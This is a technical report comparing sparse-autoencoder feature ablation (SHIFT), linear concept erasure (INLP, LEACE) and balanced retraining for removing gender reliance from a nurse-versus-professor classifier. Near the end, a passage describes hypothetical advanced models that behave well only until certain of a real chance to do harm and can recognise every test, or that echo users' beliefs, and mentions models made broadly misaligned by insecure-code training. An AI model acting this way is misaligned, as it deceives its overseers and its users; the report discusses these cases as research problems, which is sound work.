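# Removing an unwanted attribute from a classifier: sparse-feature ablation, linear concept erasure and group-balanced retraining

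## The problem and the kinds of supervision each remedy uses

A classifier assigns inputs to categories using patterns learned from labelled training examples. Some of those patterns are accidents of how the data came about. For example, a model meant to recognise a person's profession from a biography may rely on their gender, because most of the nurses in the training data are women and most of the surgeons are men. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation. Relying on it does little visible harm while new data resemble the training data, but it causes errors for people who don't fit the pattern.

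The competing remedies fall into three families. Sparse-feature ablation breaks a model's internal activations into many narrow, often interpretable components and switches off those irrelevant to the task. Concept erasure edits the activations so that no linear function of them predicts gender. Balanced retraining refits the classifier on data in which gender and profession are not correlated. Erasure and retraining need examples annotated with gender, while feature ablation can work without them. The main dispute is whether this is still an advantage when some annotations are available.

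### Nurses, professors and gender

Much of this work uses one dataset, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). The researchers searched a large web crawl for lines in which a name is followed by "is a" and an occupation title. They collected 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They took the occupation label from each biography's first sentence, then removed that sentence, so the classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest. In their made-up example, they remove "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and the remaining text mentions weight loss surgery and patient support but also contains the words "She" and "Nancy". They assigned binary gender labels based on the pronouns, which they describe as a simplification.

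The classifiers trained by De-Arteaga and colleagues picked up gender. One that records only which words occur in a biography correctly identified 71% of male surgeons as surgeons, but 54.5% of female surgeons. When the researchers removed first names and swapped gendered words for their opposites, changing nothing else, 5.5% of that classifier's predictions changed, as did 12.2% of the predictions of a classifier built on averaged word vectors. Deleting the gendered words altogether narrowed the accuracy gaps between men and women but did not close them. With names and pronouns removed, a neural network still predicted gender correctly for 68.2% of biographies in a sample where chance gives 50%, because words such as "husband" and "women" also indicate gender.

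*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reduces the dataset to a more extreme case with only two professions, which the rest of this report uses as its running example. The intended label *y* is nurse or professor, and the unwanted attribute *z* is gender. An attribute label is an annotation that gives *z* for one example. The values of *y* and *z* make four groups: male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so "is a man" fits its labels exactly as well as "is a professor", and more data of the same kind would not separate the two. The balanced set has equal numbers from all four groups.

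Most remedies rely on disambiguating data, meaning labelled data in which *z* predicts *y* less well than the intended signal does. Marks and colleagues object that such data may not exist, for instance when each class's examples come from a different source.

The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever of the four groups the classifier does worst. Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. The classifier that Marks and colleagues trained on the ambiguous set named the right profession for 61.9% of the balanced set, and its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Since the groups are equal in size, its accuracy must have been about 99% on male professors and female nurses, and about 24.5% on female professors and male nurses, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The reported worst-group accuracy is 24.4%.

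### Probes and dictionary features

To build the classifier in this example, Marks and colleagues pass each biography through Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and take the activations near the model's end. These are the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each piece of text. They average the vectors over the biography and fit a logistic regression to the result. A small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, usually a linear one, is called a probe. A probe for *y* performs the task, while a probe for *z* is used to measure whether gender is present in the activations.

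A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite an activation **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + f_n(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_n + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

The $n$ vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ are fixed directions of unit length. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many of them as **x** has dimensions. The coefficients $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ measure how strongly each direction is present, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. The vector **b** is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the reconstruction error, the part of **x** that the sum does not reproduce. Training penalises both this error and the total size of the coefficients, and the second penalty makes the sum sparse.

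A dictionary feature, or latent, is one direction together with its activation. To find out what a feature stands for, a person examines the texts on which it is most active. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated version, in which a language model receives texts with high and low activations and names the concept that the high-activation texts share.

Zero-ablation means setting $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ to zero and letting the model or probe continue with the changed activation. If a linear probe with weights **w** takes **x** as its direct input, ablating feature *i* lowers the probe's score by exactly $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$. Ablation therefore changes the score only if the feature is active and its direction overlaps with the probe's weights. Ablation leaves the error term in place, so it doesn't remove any gender information in that term.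 The error term accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations in the SAEs of Marks and colleagues.

### Stopping the use of an attribute and making it unrecoverable

"Removing gender" can mean that the classifier stops using *z* to predict profession, or that nobody can train a probe to predict *z* from the representation.

Unrecoverability has a precise definition. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, call *z* guarded against a family of predictors if none of them does better than the best constant guess. Linear guardedness is the case where the family consists of linear predictors. They prove that it holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of *z*:

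$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid z=0]=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid z=1]$$

"Use" is defined more loosely. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning is often vague and give only a necessary condition, that the model's outputs carry information about *z*. Most studies of the nurse-and-professor task measure worst-group accuracy, which captures the damage done by using gender rather than the use itself. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found classifiers that put weight on the word "women" even for occupations where men and women fared about equally.

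A probe's ability to recover an attribute from a model's activations is poor evidence that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, by removing one linguistic property at a time from its activations and measuring word-prediction accuracy. A linear probe was 85% accurate at identifying where phrases begin, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information reduced it to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 56%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was unrelated to how much word prediction depended on the property. One weakness of the method, noted in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of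 interpretability research, is that it assumes the erasure procedure removes the chosen property cleanly.

On the biographies, a treatment can make large progress on one of the two goals and little on the other. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained a language model on a subsample with equally many men and women in each profession. This lowered the correlation between the accuracy gap between women and men and the share of women in a profession from 0.76 to 0.32. Gender remained almost as easy to extract from the activations, with a score of 3.57 compared with 4.12 before. When they froze the language model and refitted only the final layer on the original skewed data, the correlation rose to 0.70. Deleting names and gendered words lowered the extraction score to 1.70, the lowest of any treatment,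 but the correlation was still 0.70.

Orgad and colleagues call the result of subsampling superficial. That is fair if other people will build on the same representation, but less fair if they will only deploy the finished classifier. The stricter goal of removing the attribute from the representation matters most when organizations share activations. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, hospitals share vectors computed from chest X-rays instead of the images.

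If no classifier in a given family can recover an attribute, then classifiers no more powerful than that family can't use it either, but more powerful ones might. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, and Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender might remain predictable among the nurses alone. He and colleagues therefore distinguish between what *y* itself reveals about *z* and what the activations add among people who share the same *y*. Where most nurses are women, knowing that someone is a nurse already suggests a woman. Editing the activations can't prevent that inference, because it requires only *y*. In the ambiguous set, *z* can be inferred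 from *y* with certainty.

Feature ablation and balanced retraining are both meant to stop the classifier from using *z*. SHIFT, the method of Marks and colleagues, ablates features that influence the classifier and that a person judges irrelevant to the task, and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, apply balanced retraining to only the last layer of a network, so a probe can still recover anything from the earlier layers that it could recover before.

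The erasure methods INLP (iterative nullspace projection) and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) aim to prevent a linear classifier from recovering *z*, and the model is supposed to stop using *z* as a result. Worst-group accuracy therefore measures a by-product of erasure. Ranking the remedies by how accurately a probe predicts *z* would penalize ablation and retraining for leaving *z* recoverable, which they do not try to prevent.

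### What each method needs to be given

All three families need task labels, since without them there is no classifier to repair. Beyond that they draw on different things.

The most direct form of supervision is attribute labels on the task data, such as the gender of each person in a set of biographies labeled by profession. These labels are easy to get in Bias in Bios because a script can count pronouns, so experiments that withhold them create an artificial scarcity. They are harder to get for other data, such as the X-rays used by He and colleagues, where the unwanted attribute is the presence of a chest tube.

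Attribute labels can also come from other data. To remove gender from word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues built a labelled training set without human annotators. They used the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" on the line between "he" and "she", the 7,500 furthest towards "she", and 7,500 neutral words.

Training an SAE takes a lot of unlabelled text. Marks and colleagues trained theirs on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. A person or a language model may also judge what a feature represents and whether it is relevant to the task. Someone may also know what the unwanted attribute is without having any labels for it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody can name the relevant concept beforehand, and they attribute the negative results about SAEs to tasks that begin with a named concept.

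| What the method may use | Feature ablation (SHIFT) | Linear erasure (INLP, LEACE) | Balanced retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task labels | Yes, to train the classifier and find the features that affect it | For the classifier; the basic eraser does not need them | Yes |
| Attribute labels on the task data | No | Yes, in the usual case | Yes, to form the groups |
| Attribute labels on other data | No | Possible substitute, if *z* has the same directions in both | Only if those data carry task labels too |
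| Unlabelled text | Yes, to train the SAE | No | No |
| Judgment of individual features | Yes | No | No |
| Knowledge of what *z* is | Not in advance | Yes | Yes |

The table describes the standard form of each family. An eraser needs attribute labels only for fitting. LEACE then applies one fixed formula to any new activation, without needing its *z*. Erasers that erase *z* separately within each profession need examples labeled with both *y* and *z*, as balanced retraining does.

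Only one step in the left-hand column is unsupervised, the training of the dictionary, because an SAE's loss uses neither *y* nor *z*. Marks and colleagues then used the task labels of the ambiguous set to find 67 features that affected the classifier. They read through all 67 and judged 55 irrelevant to telling nurses from professors, among them features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They used no other labelled data, and a person judging the features needs to know only the task, not the attribute. But the judgement that a feature concerns gender is itself information about *z*. A person still has to supply it once per feature, though this is far less work than supplying it once per biography.

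Some other ways of choosing features need attribute labels. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first replaced the human reader with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tried a variant without a judge, which trains a probe to predict gender and ablates the features that contribute most to it. Like LEACE, this variant needs gender labels. For comparison, Marks and colleagues similarly chose 55 features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set. *SAEBench* (2025), a test suite for comparing SAEs, also chooses features by their contribution to a probe, to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language-model judge.

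Choosing how many features to ablate can also use attribute labels, which is easy to overlook. Karvonen and colleagues call the best number an open problem, and anyone who chooses it by trying several values on a balanced set relies on the attribute labels used to build that set. Two experiments can therefore share a dictionary and both report "SAE ablation" but have different label budgets, meaning the number and kind of attribute labels that a method is allowed to use.

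## Ablating dictionary features without attribute labels

SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) repairs a classifier that has learned to rely on an unwanted attribute. Marks and colleagues first estimate how much each dictionary feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on its biased training data. They then inspect the features that contribute most, zero-ablate those that are irrelevant to the task, and optionally refit the probe on the same data.

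### Finding the features that affect the classifier

The classifier includes every step from the words of a biography to the probe's output, so a feature at any step can affect the answer. Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M. One covers the embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the model processes any context. The other 18 cover three places in each of the model's six layers: the output of the attention block, which moves information between positions; the output of the MLP block, which processes each position separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both blocks add their outputs.

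Replacing an activation with its SAE decomposition leaves its value unchanged as long as the decomposition includes the error term. A researcher can then alter each coefficient $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ separately and see how the output changes.

For SHIFT, the output of interest is the loss $m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$, where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The effect of a feature with activation $a$ is the change in loss when $a$ becomes zero:

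$$\mathrm{IE}(a;x) = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x)$$

A positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature. Measuring the effect exactly takes one run of the model per feature, and the dictionaries contain hundreds of thousands of features, so Marks and colleagues estimate it instead.

The cheaper estimate is first-order. It takes the slope of the loss at the feature's current activation and extends it in a straight line to zero:

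$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{first-order}} = -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all features. The estimate is inaccurate where the loss curves. For example, suppose a toy classifier has a single feature $a$ and loss $\log(1+e^{-4a})$. At $a = 1$, the classifier is already confident, so the loss is nearly flat, and the first-order estimate is that setting $a$ to zero raises the loss by only 0.07. The true increase is 0.67, because at zero the classifier gives both classes equal probability.

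The more expensive estimate, integrated gradients, averages the slope at ten points between zero and the current activation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{integrated}} = -a \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\,\frac{k}{10}a}$$

In the toy example this gives 0.77, which is too high but much closer. Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on a grammar task. The first-order estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where one would also expect features that respond to single words such as "she". Integrated gradients corrected much of the error, so the researchers used this method for the biographies. It takes more compute because it needs ten gradients instead of one, and a separate round for each successive part of the model.

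They then add up each feature's effect over all the words in a biography, average over biographies, and keep the features whose average effect exceeds a threshold in either direction. For Pythia-70M, this left the 67 features mentioned earlier. Choosing a lower threshold gives a person more features to read.

This step can't separate gender from profession. In the ambiguous set, a feature that detects "she" and a feature that detects "RN" both help the classifier give the expected label, so both are listed. The person reading the list has to tell them apart.

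### Reading and ablating the features

Marks and colleagues judged a Pythia feature by the passages that activate it most in The Pile, a large collection of general text, and by the tokens whose predicted probability changes most when they ablate it. One attention feature is active on female-related words in biographies of women and makes "husband" and "née" more likely, so they ablated it. They kept a residual-stream feature that responds to "RN" and "nurse". Many of the 67 features detect gendered pronouns or names, and only a few respond to professional content such as nursing or academic science.

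Features like these are easy to interpret. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of features from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on the biography classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random dictionary features and 36.0 for individual neurons with large effects on the same classifier. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expect that a more representative group would have disagreed more. They also noticed that raters tended to describe a feature by its topic and overlook its grammatical role. This hardly matters for a feature that fires on "she", but it could matter for an attribute that shows in how people write rather than which words they use.

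Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT can be used without knowing the unwanted attribute in advance. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because they had picked gender as the attribute before they read any features. Someone who knew only that the task was to tell nurses from professors might well have chosen the same 55 features, since many of them detect pronouns.

The person interpreting the features also sees text from outside the ambiguous set. Marks and colleagues stress that they used no additional biographies, but the Pile presumably mentions female professors and male nurses, and seeing a feature fire on "she" in many contexts helps the person recognise it as a gender feature. Someone who saw only the ambiguous biographies could probably still recognise a detector of female pronouns. They couldn't rule out a feature that fires on "she" only when "she" is a nurse, but that would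 be a strange feature for a language model to learn. Such alternatives would be harder to dismiss for subtler attributes.

Marks and colleagues then ablate the chosen features at every word. As an optional last step, they fit a new probe to the resulting activations, again using the ambiguous set, without changing the language model. This step could in principle undo the repair. The biased labels still match gender perfectly, so the new probe will use gender information if enough of it survives in the SAEs' error terms or in features that fell below the threshold.

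### Results on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Marks and colleagues ran the experiment on Pythia-70M and on Gemma-2-2B, a much larger open model from Google for which SAEs were already available. In the Gemma classifier, 46 features exceeded the threshold, and they judged 43 of these irrelevant. The table gives percentage accuracies on the balanced set. The gender columns show how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so their ideal value is 50.

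| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
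| SHIFT with refitting | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline (uses gender labels) | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline (uses gender labels) | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Oracle (trained on the balanced set) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With refitting, SHIFT comes within three points of the oracle's worst-group accuracy on Pythia and within 0.2 points on Gemma. The refitted probes did not go back to using gender, even though doing so would have fit the labels. This is the experiment's strongest result, because a probe trained on the same labels without ablation gets a worst-group accuracy of only 24.4% on Pythia and 18.2% on Gemma.

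On Gemma, ablation without refitting looks much weaker, with a worst-group accuracy of only 50.0%. Gender is not the cause, since the output matches it only 51.5% of the time. The four groups are equal in size, so the reported figures imply an average accuracy of 74.5% on female professors and male nurses. One of these is the worst group, at 50%, so the other must be at about 99%. The classifier has apparently started to favour one profession over the other. A likely reason is that the probe's threshold was set when the ablated features still contributed to the score, and it does not change until the probe is refitted.

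The two skylines ablate as many features or neurons as SHIFT does, but use the balanced set's gender labels to choose them. Marks and colleagues conclude from the comparison with the feature skyline that human readers choose features optimally or nearly so. On Gemma, the skyline's worst-group accuracy is 56.7%, compared with 50.0% for SHIFT. On Pythia, SHIFT appears to lead by 13 points, but the skyline's three figures are inconsistent. Its profession accuracy of 88.5% and gender accuracy of 54.3% imply an average accuracy of 84.2% on female professors and male nurses. If one of those groups had the reported worst-group accuracy of 62.9%, the other would have to be above 100%. The same problem arises if the worst group is male professors or female nurses. At least one figure must therefore be wrong, or come from groups of unequal size. There is also no skyline with refitting, which would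 be the proper comparison for SHIFT's best results.

The random ablations are a weak control because zeroing an inactive feature does nothing, and in the Pythia dictionaries only 12 to 45% of features are active anywhere in a batch of 512 tokens. A more informative control would be to ablate every feature on the list without inspecting any of them. For Gemma, this would mean ablating 46 features instead of 43, though the three that were kept may be the ones that carry the profession. Marks and colleagues don't report such a run, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from inspecting the features and how much from the list itself.

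The experiment gives better evidence that dictionary features are the right units to ablate. Marks and colleagues also tried applying SHIFT to individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Choosing neurons using gender labels did not solve the problem, because the neurons with the most influence on gender were also useful for recognising the profession. On Gemma, ablating them lowered worst-group accuracy to 5.6%.

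Concept bottleneck probing is the only baseline in the table that, like SHIFT, attempts a repair without attribute labels. It restricts the probe's input to measures of how similar a biography is to concepts that matter for the task. Marks and colleagues adapted it from work on image classifiers. They chose 20 keywords, ten related to nursing (such as "hospital", "triage" and "medication") and ten related to professors (such as "tenure", "faculty" and "dissertation"). For each keyword, they took the language model's activation on its last token and subtracted the average over all 20, because the raw vectors were nearly parallel. They then computed the cosine similarity between each biography's averaged activation and each keyword vector, and trained a logistic regression on these 20 similarities using the ambiguous set.

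Concept bottleneck probing requires someone who knows the intended task well enough to list its vocabulary, but it requires no knowledge of the unwanted attribute, no SAE and no one to interpret features. Gender can still get in if the vector for "nurse" points partly towards women, which may be why the output on Pythia still matched gender 60.1% of the time. Gemma showed no such leak, and worst-group accuracy there was 86.7%, far higher than SHIFT without refitting and about six points lower than SHIFT with it. On Pythia, the method trailed refitted SHIFT by 21 points. If Gemma, the larger model, is the better guide, 20 well-chosen words achieve most of what the dictionaries do.

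INLP and LEACE are not among the baselines. Marks and colleagues list them under related work, along with group-balancing methods, and say that all of these techniques need disambiguating labelled data, which their setting rules out. Leaving them out is consistent with that rule but leaves a gap, because the feature skyline and the oracle break the same rule to show how much labels would help, and an eraser fitted on the balanced set could have served the same purpose. An eraser could also learn the gender direction without any labelled biographies of male nurses by using other text, as the word-list method of Ravfogel and colleagues does for word vectors.

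### Deleting gendered words

The most damaging comparison for SHIFT came from critics who later repeated the Pythia experiment. When they ablated only the 10 irrelevant features in the embedding dictionary, profession accuracy was 85.6% and worst-group accuracy was 72.3%, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from ablating all 55 features. Ablating only the other 45 gave about 84% and 58.5%.

A token has the same embedding in every context, so an embedding feature can only depend on which token is present. Ablating the feature replaces the vectors of certain words with less informative ones in every biography. This is close to removing the words from the text, which the critics tried next. They deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the ambiguous set. Using activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe reached a profession accuracy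 of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with refitting.

The match depends on which layer the probe is trained on. When the critics used layer 4, as in the original experiment, word deletion gave only 86.5%. They don't explain why they chose layer 1, and if they compared layers on the balanced set, the choice used its gender labels. Marks and colleagues tuned their probe settings for the original classifier and the oracle, but not for SHIFT. So the evidence shows that word deletion can equal SHIFT on this task, but not that it would for someone without balanced data to check against.

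Still, the task is easy, because telling a nurse from a professor requires no understanding of context. Using a different language model, the critics skipped its layers and trained on the averaged embeddings, which amount to a record of which words a biography contains. After word deletion, a probe trained on the ambiguous set scored 92.7%, compared with 89% for a probe trained on unbiased data, although which probe scored higher could vary between training runs.

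Deletion worked this well even though De-Arteaga and colleagues found that other words, such as "husband", still reveal gender. In the ambiguous set, these words still predict the expected label, but they are weak signals compared with words such as "hospital" and "university", and a probe relies mostly on the stronger signals. Deletion would be less effective if the profession were hard to recognise, or if a great many words each revealed the attribute slightly.

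Word deletion uses no attribute labels, but the person doing it must know that gender is the problem, that it shows in particular words, and which words those are. This is easy for English pronouns and titles, but no comparable list exists for social class or for the house style of a hospital's records. SHIFT doesn't need such a list if the SAE has learned suitable features and a reader recognises them. One could also combine the two methods by reading the features, noticing that many of them detect pronouns, and then deleting the pronouns from the text. On this task, that would take as much reading as SHIFT does, but the classifier could afterwards run without an SAE.

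Samuel Marks, first author of the SHIFT paper, accepts the criticism. In his reply, he distinguishes showing that a method works as intended from showing that it is better than the alternatives. SHIFT could have failed to work as intended if ablation had left enough gender information for the refitted probe to relearn it, but this did not happen. Marks agrees that word deletion refutes the claim that SHIFT is better than the alternatives on the nurse-and-professor task.

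Marks is also not convinced by the defence that word deletion will obviously fail on harder tasks while nothing suggests that SHIFT will. SHIFT may have worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail on the same tasks. The best evidence against this explanation comes from results without the embedding features. Ablating only the other 45 features raised worst-group accuracy on Pythia from 24.4% to 58.5%, and SHIFT with refitting reached 92.9% on Gemma, whose SAEs don't cover the embeddings. However, features in later layers can also be simple word detectors, and Marks calls the evidence that SHIFT would work more generally very weak.

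Marks argues in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability progress* that solving a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy problem, is evidence that an insight into a model is real. By that standard, the experiment is weaker evidence than it first seemed, because someone with a list of pronouns can also solve the toy biography task. In an exchange on X, Marks concluded from strong baselines like this one that the original experiment supports SAEs less than people thought, and that tasks on which any interpretability method beats the alternatives are rarer than people thought.

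Marks still thinks SHIFT has an advantage over word deletion because it can reveal a spurious correlation that nobody had noticed, whereas word deletion only helps once someone knows about the correlation. He doesn't put much weight on this, and has said elsewhere that he is not sure interpretability is useful for discovering such correlations. Simpler tools can also find some of them. Marks mentions linear probes that have done so, and a person can also read the weights of a word-count classifier, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did.

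### When no data isolate the attribute

Marks bases his case for SHIFT on a different situation, in which someone knows that a classifier relies on the wrong signal but cannot collect examples that separate that signal from the right one. He attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the value lies in overseeing how a model reaches its answers when no data isolate the faulty part of its processing. He finds the biography experiment impressive because the repair used no labelled data isolating gender. The only other technique he knows of that works without such data is the concept bottleneck.

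Word deletion also works without disambiguating data, as long as the attribute shows in a known set of words. Marks acknowledges in a footnote that this makes him less confident that SHIFT will succeed on harder tasks, but he maintains that the conceptual argument survives. That seems right, but the setting in which SHIFT has few competitors is narrower than "no disambiguating data". It also excludes attributes that someone can strip from the input by hand, and tasks whose vocabulary fits into 20 keywords.

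Such settings may be rare. In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, asks Marks whether he expects the problem to arise in practice. Shah does not expect it to, provided that people can put significant effort into creating the missing data, as they would have to for interpretability. SHIFT needs trained dictionaries for many places in the model and a person to read the features, and the same resources might be enough to create a few hundred biographies of male nurses.

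Marks answers part of this in a later essay, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, which gives examples of obstacles that effort may not overcome. The most ordinary example is a pneumonia classifier that learns to recognise the hospital, because all its positive training X-rays come from one hospital and all its negative ones from another. Breaking the link between hospital and diagnosis might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. Better data would be expensive but not impossible to get, so Shah's comparison of costs still applies.

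Two other examples in the essay concern advanced AI systems, and money may not help with these. In one, a model might behave well only until it is certain that it has a real opportunity to do harm. If it can recognise every artificial test, researchers can't obtain any input that distinguishes it from a trustworthy model. In the other, a model might report what its user believes instead of what it takes to be true. Researchers can construct inputs on which these two policies give different answers, but by assumption they can't tell which policy a model is following.

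These examples fit Marks's argument better than the X-rays do, but they are also much harder for SHIFT. The features for nurses and professors were easy to interpret, because a feature that fires on "she" plainly has nothing to do with nursing. To repair a model that echoes its user's beliefs, a person would have to distinguish a feature for "true" from a feature for "true according to well-informed people", and the two would be active on almost the same texts. Someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones may have the same difficulty with the features, even after looking at the texts they fire on. SHIFT needs a setting where the data are hard to separate but the features are easy to separate. The biographies have easily separated features, but their data are hard to separate only because existing examples were left out.

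Marks's view has also moved somewhat closer to Shah's. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he advises people outside research to try improving the data or the supervision of outputs before turning to interpretability. His rule of thumb is that interpretability is unlikely to beat the best standard methods when a problem is easy to elicit and detect in a model's behaviour. Reliance on gender is easy to detect once a balanced set exists, so by this rule SHIFT is unlikely to keep its advantage when attribute labels become available.

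Marks says experiments are needed to determine whether SHIFT does more than delete words. He suggests a comparison on the Amazon reviews used by Karvonen and colleagues, where the task is to separate a review's sentiment from the product's category. The vocabulary that reveals a product's category is open-ended, so nobody could list every word to delete. No one appears to have published this comparison.

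Later work has taken the idea beyond classifiers. Marks and colleagues developed a technique for controlling what a language model learns from flawed training data. They first tested it on multiple-choice questions with a spurious cue, a setting Marks considers only slightly richer than classification. They then applied it to a model trained to write insecure code. Such training can also make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. According to *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, their model still learned to write insecure code but was up to ten times less misaligned than models trained on the same data in the usual way. There is no obvious set of words that one could delete from the code to get the same effect.

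## Erasing an attribute with labels: INLP and LEACE

Attribute labels make it possible to find where a model stores gender without inspecting its features. An eraser uses activations paired with labels for *z* to find the directions that carry gender, then removes those directions from every activation. INLP finds these directions one probe at a time, while LEACE computes the whole edit in a single step.

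### Projecting out one probe after another

Ravfogel and colleagues begin by training a linear probe with weights **w** to predict *z* from the activation **x**. The probe's score depends on **x** only through the product **w**·**x**, so INLP removes that component:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}}\,\mathbf{w}$$

This is the orthogonal projection onto the nullspace of **w**, the set of vectors whose dot product with the probe's weights is zero. The old probe can no longer predict gender from the projected activations, but a new probe trained on them usually can, because several directions each contain some information about gender. INLP therefore trains a new probe, projects out its direction, and repeats until new probes do no better than guessing the more common gender. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones,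 so the projections combine into a single matrix that can be applied to any new activation.

For a binary attribute, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors and 300 on BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand. After ten rounds, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions defined by word pairs such as "he" and "she".

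INLP needs many rounds partly because the direction that best predicts gender often differs from the direction between the average activations for men and women. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x_1 = z + e$ and $x_2 = e$, where $z$ is +1 for women and −1 for men, and $e$ is useful information unrelated to gender. The best probe uses the difference $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$ exactly. Projecting out that direction leaves both coordinates equal to $e + z/2$, which still depends on gender. A second round removes the only remaining dimension, which also removes $e$.

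It is hard to decide when to stop INLP. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions, but probes still did better than always guessing the most common category. Running too many rounds also does harm. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), found that most of INLP's effects on word vectors came after it had achieved linear guardedness.

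For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues changed the procedure so that it would also hide gender within each profession. In each round they trained the probe on people from one randomly chosen profession.

### When no linear probe can do better than a constant

Belrose and colleagues replaced the search for directions with a condition that an eraser can meet exactly. As the first section explained, linear guardedness holds when the average activation is the same for every value of *z*. An equivalent condition uses the cross-covariance $\Sigma_{xz}$, which lists the covariance of each coordinate of **x** with *z*. If *z* is 0 or 1, and a share *p* of people have *z* = 1, then

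$$\Sigma_{xz} = p(1-p)\,\boldsymbol{\delta}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid z=1]-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid z=0]$$

So the cross-covariance is zero exactly when the two averages coincide.

The proof that equal averages are enough relies on the loss being convex, meaning that it curves upwards, as the loss of logistic regression does. With a convex loss, replacing each woman's score with the women's average score never raises the average loss, and the same is true for men. A linear probe's average score for a group is its score for the group's average activation, so two groups with the same average activation also have the same average score. The probe can therefore do no better than giving everyone the same score.

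For the converse, suppose a constant guess already minimises the logistic loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the probe's weights must then be zero at that guess. This slope is the cross-covariance with its sign reversed, so the cross-covariance must also be zero.

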